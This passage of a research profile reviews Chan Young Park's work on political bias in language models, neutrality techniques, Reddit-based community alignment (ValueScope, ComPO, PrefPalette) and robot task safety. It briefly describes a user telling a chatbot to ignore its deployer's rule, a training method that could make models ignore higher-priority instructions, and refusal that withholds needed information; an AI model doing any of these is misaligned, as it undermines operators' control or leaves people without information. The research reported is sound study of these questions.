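In a further test, Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts and opinion pieces about the statements. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in the longer pieces. The answers generally shifted towards the economic right and the libertarian end of the social axis. The paper recommends testing models on tasks people actually use them for, and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested.

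Researchers still use the political compass. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent way to compare many models, citing evidence that their leanings point in the same direction on other questionnaires. It also accepts that the results describe positions on this test, not open-ended political reasoning. That compromise is reasonable, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten multiple-choice wordings, though their exact positions were less stable.

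Later work found a source of bias that the 2023 experiments did not isolate. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores text by how much people would approve of it. The MIT News article *Some language reward models exhibit political bias* reports that reward models consistently leaned left, and that larger ones leaned further, even when the researchers trained them only on datasets of supposedly objective truths.

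### Approximating political neutrality

Two years after the award, Park was the third of 12 authors on a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, alongside Feng and Tsvetkov. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, supply a philosophical argument for what Park had told the press. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no system can fully achieve it:

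- Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.
- A moderate position between left and right is still a political position.
- Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind a system are hidden.

They also give technical reasons: people choose the training data and give the feedback, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

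These arguments vary in strength. Neutrality may be possible even if it is hard to verify, and the technical obstacles might shrink. The first argument depends on how strictly one defines neutrality. Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind may be possible for someone who accepts tolerance as a starting point. It requires only that political principles not depend on the claim that one view of the good life is superior.

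The paper proposes aiming for partial neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. It sets out eight techniques, of which four apply to a single answer, three to the behaviour of one system, and one to all the AI systems available.

| Level | Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
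| Output | Avoidance | The model gives a related fact instead | The choice of fact can itself suggest a view |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still persuade people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | All users get similar answers, and comparable topics get similar treatment | The system can't adapt to the user |
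| System | Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System | System transparency | Developers publish the system's leanings | Informed users can still be swayed |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different leanings | Users need to know the leanings, and some systems may spread misinformation |

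Developers can't adopt all eight at once, because a system that mirrors each user can't also give everyone the same answer. For a single answer, the paper suggests choosing by context, either with fixed rules or by letting users choose the responses they prefer. Fixed rules are easier to inspect but handle borderline questions badly, while user choice is more flexible but may favour the majority.

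To support transparency, Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a system's leanings on several dimensions and their likely sources. Each country would need its own label because political divisions differ between countries. The paper leaves open who would decide what goes on the label. This may be the hardest part, since choosing the dimensions is also a political decision.

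Its mathematical definitions also have gaps. The definition of diversity requires the answers of different systems to vary by more than some threshold, so a market of moderately and extremely left-wing systems could meet it without a single conservative one. Avoidance requires an answer to be far enough from the one the user would prefer, so an answer slanted the opposite way would qualify.

If the political spectrum has no neutral point, it's hard to say what a system that approximates neutrality is getting closer to. The paper addresses this by comparing the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. The criteria are sensible, but people with different politics will weigh them differently.

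Fisher and colleagues also tested how existing models answer open-ended political questions, using 20 question formats from Röttger's earlier work. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 in about 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. When asked about rights in the UN's human rights declaration, it gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. The researchers had wanted direct answers to those questions, which is a defensible preference but not a politically neutral one.

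Developers have since replaced all four models. The scoring was also weak, because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and two people checked only 15 outputs from each dataset. Agreement was 75%. The results are good enough to show broad differences between cautious and outspoken models, but the precise percentages are much less certain.

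## Postdoctoral work, community values and the move to Texas, 2024–2026

Park had finished her PhD and was in her second postdoctoral post when she and her coauthors presented the political neutrality paper in 2025. Her first, from September 2024 to March 2025, was at the University of Washington with Yejin Choi, the paper's last author. In March 2025 Park joined the AI Interaction and Learning team at Microsoft Research. Her CV lists this as a postdoctoral post, while *Chan Young Park*, a profile from the research funder Schmidt Sciences, lists her as a visiting researcher.

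She became an assistant professor at UT Austin's School of Information in August 2026. The school had announced the appointment almost a year earlier in *Drs. Chan Young Park and Jiaxin Pei to Join iSchool Faculty* (2025). Her teaching includes a new course on post-training, the methods developers use after pretraining to shape what a model can do and how it behaves.

Much of the research Park published in these years began during her PhD. Her research statement described two unfinished projects that used Reddit votes, one to identify the norms of online communities and one to adapt language models to them. These became ValueScope and ComPO. Both belong to pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people with differing values instead of following one averaged set of preferences.

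### ValueScope: measuring unwritten norms

Park's earlier dataset, NormVio, covered written rules that moderators enforce. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured unwritten norms in 13 Reddit communities on gender, politics, science and finance. Park shared first authorship with Shuyue Stella Li and Hayoung Jung, two University of Washington students she had mentored.

ValueScope adapts the return potential model, a 1966 idea from social science. The model plots how much approval people give a behaviour at each degree of that behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that members of a hobby forum react to sarcasm like this:

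| Level of sarcasm | None | Slight | Moderate | Heavy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The curve peaks at slight sarcasm, the level members like best, and drops below zero between moderate and heavy sarcasm. The positive values add up to 7 and the negative ones to 4, a difference of 3. Because the difference is positive, members of this forum enforce the norm more through approval than disapproval. A second forum might have a curve of the same shape with values a tenth as large. Its members would like the same level of sarcasm best but care much less about it. Park and colleagues call this strength of feeling norm intensity.

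Drawing such a curve for a real community takes two measurements. The first is how strongly each comment shows the behaviour. The team had GPT-4 judge which of two comments was, for instance, more formal, then trained small classifiers to reproduce those judgments. A comment's score depends on how often it wins such comparisons. The team did this for politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour and formality, and measured wordiness by counting characters.

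The second measurement is members' approval. The team trained a separate reward model for each subreddit to predict a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes from the comment, the title of the post it answered and the time. Given two real comments, the models identified the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

Sarcastic comments also differ from sincere ones in what they are about, so plotting votes against sarcasm would be misleading. To isolate each trait, the team had the language model Llama 3 rewrite up to 50,000 comments per subreddit at five levels of that trait while keeping the content the same. In the paper's illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and predicted approval from 2 to 5. Under this method, the three-point increase counts as the effect of the added formality.

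As a result, the curves show predicted votes on machine-written comments that nobody posted. Automatic filters removed a third of the rewrites. In a sample of the rest, people familiar with the communities considered 71% good enough to post, compared with 91% of the original comments. So a low prediction may sometimes reflect awkward wording rather than the community's attitude to the trait.

Still, many of the curves match what is already known about these communities. Members of r/askscience favoured supportive comments much more than members of its parody, r/shittyaskscience, did. In the politics subreddits, formal and neutral comments did about equally well, and approval fell steeply as comments became more casual. Approval outweighed disapproval in every group of communities, most strongly in the gender subreddits and least in the political ones.

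The team also tracked the norms from 2019 to 2023. In r/republican and r/democrats, the measured preference for humour and supportiveness rose steeply in the second half of 2020, around the US presidential election, and then declined until 2023. The election had less effect on r/libertarian, where the preference for supportiveness rose over the whole period. In the UT Austin School of Information's *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool's Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026), Park cites the election as an example of how "dynamic and context-dependent" norms turned out to be.

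The election is a plausible cause of the rise, but the evidence comes from two forums and one election, in a year that also had a pandemic and mass protests. The graph plots norm intensity, which the team defines as including both approval and disapproval, so the rise does not by itself show growing appreciation.

A second event showed a similar pattern. In 2021, members unhappy with the aggressive culture of the investing forum r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new forum's norms moved away from those of the original and towards those of calmer forums such as r/stocks. People who wrote in both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks also adjusted, writing more formally and supportively in r/stocks.

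Park and colleagues suggest that moderators could use these measurements to spot norms that are about to change. In their data, norms shifted more where members felt strongly but agreed less. Together, these two factors explained 9% to 28% of the variation in later changes, depending on the trait, so a moderator relying on them would miss many changes.

### Three ways to give models community values

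ValueScope describes communities. Three related projects used similar material to change what language models write or to predict what a community will like.

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, left the main language model unchanged and supplied it with comments from smaller ones. They trained each small model on text from one community, starting with the six collections of partisan news and Reddit posts from the 2023 political bias study. When a user asks a question, every small model comments on it, and the main model uses the comments in one of three modes:

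- In Overton mode, it summarizes all the comments to show the range of reasonable views.
- In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best fits a value or group the user has named and bases its answer on that.
- In distributional mode, it works out the probability of each answer separately for each comment, then averages the results by each community's share of the population.

In an invented example of the third mode, one community makes up 60% of a population, and its comment leads to an 80% probability of "yes". The comment from the other 40% leads to a 30% probability. The combined probability is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

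In the first mode, answers covered 68.5% more of the values that a reference dataset lists for each situation. This is a relative gain from a low starting point. With the six default small models, ChatGPT's answers still covered only about 29% of the listed values, and this rose to 38% when the team added small models trained on the cultures of different continents. Coverage may have stayed low partly because only about half of the small models' comments showed up in the main models' final answers.

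With this method, adding a neglected community requires training only one more small model. Other researchers have since used the method for comparison, including in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025).

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained the main model itself in *ComPO*, putting the name of a subreddit before each question. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of Reddit comments from 187 subreddits. Early comments have more time to gather votes, so the team counted one comment as preferred over another only if it was posted later and had at least twice as many upvotes.

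The team then tuned Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, with direct preference optimization, a common way of training on such pairs. It gives each answer a score:

score(answer) = log [ p(answer | community, question) / p₀(answer | community, question) ]

Here p is the answer's probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the model as it was before this stage. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's. Because the formula includes the community, the model can learn to favour one answer for r/askliberal and a different one for r/Conservative.

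The team asked people which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. Across eight subreddits, people chose ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and the answer of a model tuned without community names 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The margin was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Replacing the correct subreddit name with a random one made the answers worse, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about each community.

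The judges did not fully represent the communities, though. About 42% were not occasional users of the subreddit they were judging and had instead browsed it for five to ten minutes. Results for the history forums were mixed.

ComPO's training does not explain why a community likes an answer. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this by breaking preferences down into 19 attributes. Nine are stylistic, such as humour and directness, and ten are basic values from psychology, such as tradition and achievement. A large model rewrote comments to have more or less of one attribute, and the team trained a small model for each attribute to recognize the difference. A final model then learned from Reddit votes how much weight to give each attribute in each context.

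Across 45 subreddits, PrefPalette predicted which of two comments had the higher score 84.9% of the time. The paper's abstract emphasizes a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o. That figure is relative to GPT-4o's accuracy of 57.9%, and GPT-4o had no training on these communities' votes. ValueScope's preference model, a tougher comparison, reached 83.7%. All the systems that learned from votes did much worse on newer comments. PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3% when the team trained it on data from 2022 and tested it on data from January 2023.

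The attribute weights are therefore the more useful contribution. They suggest, for example, that readers of r/AskHistorians reward long answers and that readers of r/MaliciousCompliance, a forum for stories about spitefully following instructions to the letter, reward sarcasm. These results are sensible, but the effects may be small. The team found a correlation of only 0.12 between length and preference on r/AskHistorians.

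### Are votes a good measure of values?

ValueScope, ComPO and PrefPalette all treat votes as a sign of what a community values. But votes come from members active enough to cast them, and those members may reward things that are false, cruel or unpopular with everyone else. A model that learns from these votes could reproduce the community's prejudices.

Net scores also hide disagreement, since a score of 10 could mean ten upvotes and no downvotes, or 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to treat each community as uniform because Reddit doesn't release individual votes. They warn that this could alienate members who disagree with the majority, and that personalized models could reinforce echo chambers. They call ComPO a prototype and recommend combining it with methods that present several viewpoints and let users control the personalization.

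Li and colleagues concede that upvotes may show what is locally popular rather than what is desirable. They propose filters that keep only preferences "flagged as socially helpful". *Modular Pluralism* has a related problem, because a hateful group could train its own small model and plug it in. Feng and colleagues respond that whoever runs the system should make sure none of the small models were built for malicious purposes.

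These replies are reasonable, but they leave the hardest decision to someone else. Somebody would have to define the values that a filter for socially helpful values lets through, and that person's views would then override the community's. The political neutrality paper's proposal that models present all reasonable views has the same problem, since somebody must decide which views are reasonable. None of the projects tested its proposed safeguards, so it is unclear how much of a community's character would remain with them in place.

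Votes do have one advantage over paid ratings, the usual alternative. As Li and colleagues point out, paid raters may choose the answer that makes them look good, for example by preferring a nature documentary to reality television. Reddit users vote on what they read, mostly without anyone watching. Their votes are therefore a good record of what they enjoy, which is narrower than what they value.

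### Robots and conflicting instructions

Park also published work on more direct safety questions. In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can plan household tasks for robots without causing harm. The two corresponding authors were Park and Youngjae Yu of Yonsei University, where Park had studied. The paper spells her name "Chanyoung Park", like that of the KAIST researcher, but it gives her University of Washington affiliation, and her CV lists the paper.

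The study uses 942 written scenarios of two kinds. In the first, the model is given a harmful command, such as to cut a cable holding up a television, and should refuse. In the second, the command is innocent but the situation is risky. For example, a model asked to toast a sandwich still in a flammable wrapper should agree and remove the wrapper first. The models wrote their plans in a formal planning language so a program could simulate each step and find where the plan went wrong.

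Of the 13 models, 12 refused at least 82% of the harmful commands, and all 13 accepted every innocent one. They did far worse at planning. OpenAI's o1 did best, producing a complete and safe plan in 44.75% of the risky situations, compared with 41.75% for GPT-4o. The most common mistake was leaving out a necessary step, which accounted for 34 of o1's 55.25 percentage points of failure.

The gap between the two tests is the most useful finding. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, refused 99.1% of the harmful commands but produced no safe plans. A model can evidently recognize a harmful request without understanding the physical situation, so testing only refusals would falsely reassure a developer.

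The failure rates somewhat overstate the danger. In 12.25% of cases, o1 failed because its plan broke the rules of the planning language, so a robot could not have carried it out. In the remaining cases, it succeeded about 51% of the time. The tests gave the models a written description of each scene, whereas a real robot has to detect the wrapper for itself. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact scores are out of date.

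Son and colleagues identified the problem but did not propose a solution. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) cite that study and argue that practical ways of stopping robots from taking risky actions remain underexplored. They propose a small separate model that checks an image of the scene and the robot's next action, while the main model does the planning. The small model can warn, for example, that watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous.

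In her other 2025 paper on robots, Park and her co-first author, Jillian Fisher, try to improve how models that handle both images and text reason through low-level steps.

Her current grant concerns a different safety problem. A chatbot can get conflicting instructions from several sources, including the company that deploys it and the person using it. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot never to reveal other customers' orders, and a user might tell it to ignore that rule. Schmidt Sciences is funding research on having models reason about which instruction takes priority before they answer. Sachin Kumar, Park's longtime coauthor, leads the project at Ohio State, and Park is co-principal investigator. The $178,319 grant runs from January 2026 to June 2027.

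The project builds on *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025), which Park and Kumar coauthored. The team warns that someone could use the same method to train a model that consistently ignores its higher-priority instructions. The work is also relevant to the objection about votes, because a model that adapts to a community's preferences needs some rules that those preferences can't override, and it has to recognize them.

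Park's CV dates from before she started in Texas, and the most recent papers on it are from 2025.

### Park's views on alignment and safety

When she arrived in Texas, Park told the UT Austin School of Information that most current alignment methods optimize for the preferences of an average person. "But there is no average human," she said. She wants to align models with the communities, cultures and individuals they serve. She made a similar argument in her thesis, but now puts more emphasis on how developers train models to behave.

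Park's fullest comments on safety are in her research statement, which is undated but cites none of her own work from after November 2023. She writes that her main goal is to "ensure AI model safety and prevent harm to users". The harms she discusses there come mostly from social bias. She calls for evaluations that cover many kinds of use and that researchers keep updating as models and language change, because a fixed test soon stops being informative. She also plans to work with public policy researchers so that safety measures from NLP get used in practice.

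At Texas, Park intends to extend her work beyond bias to robots and to systems in which several AI models work together and represent different people's interests. She says that with robots, "the stakes of getting context wrong are much more concrete". In *Working with Me*, a page for prospective students, she describes her new research group's aim as "socially intelligent AI systems" and says that the Texas Advanced Computing Center is providing computing time for training models.

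Park doesn't discuss catastrophic risk from AI, or whether developers should pause their work, in the research statement or in the August 2026 profile.
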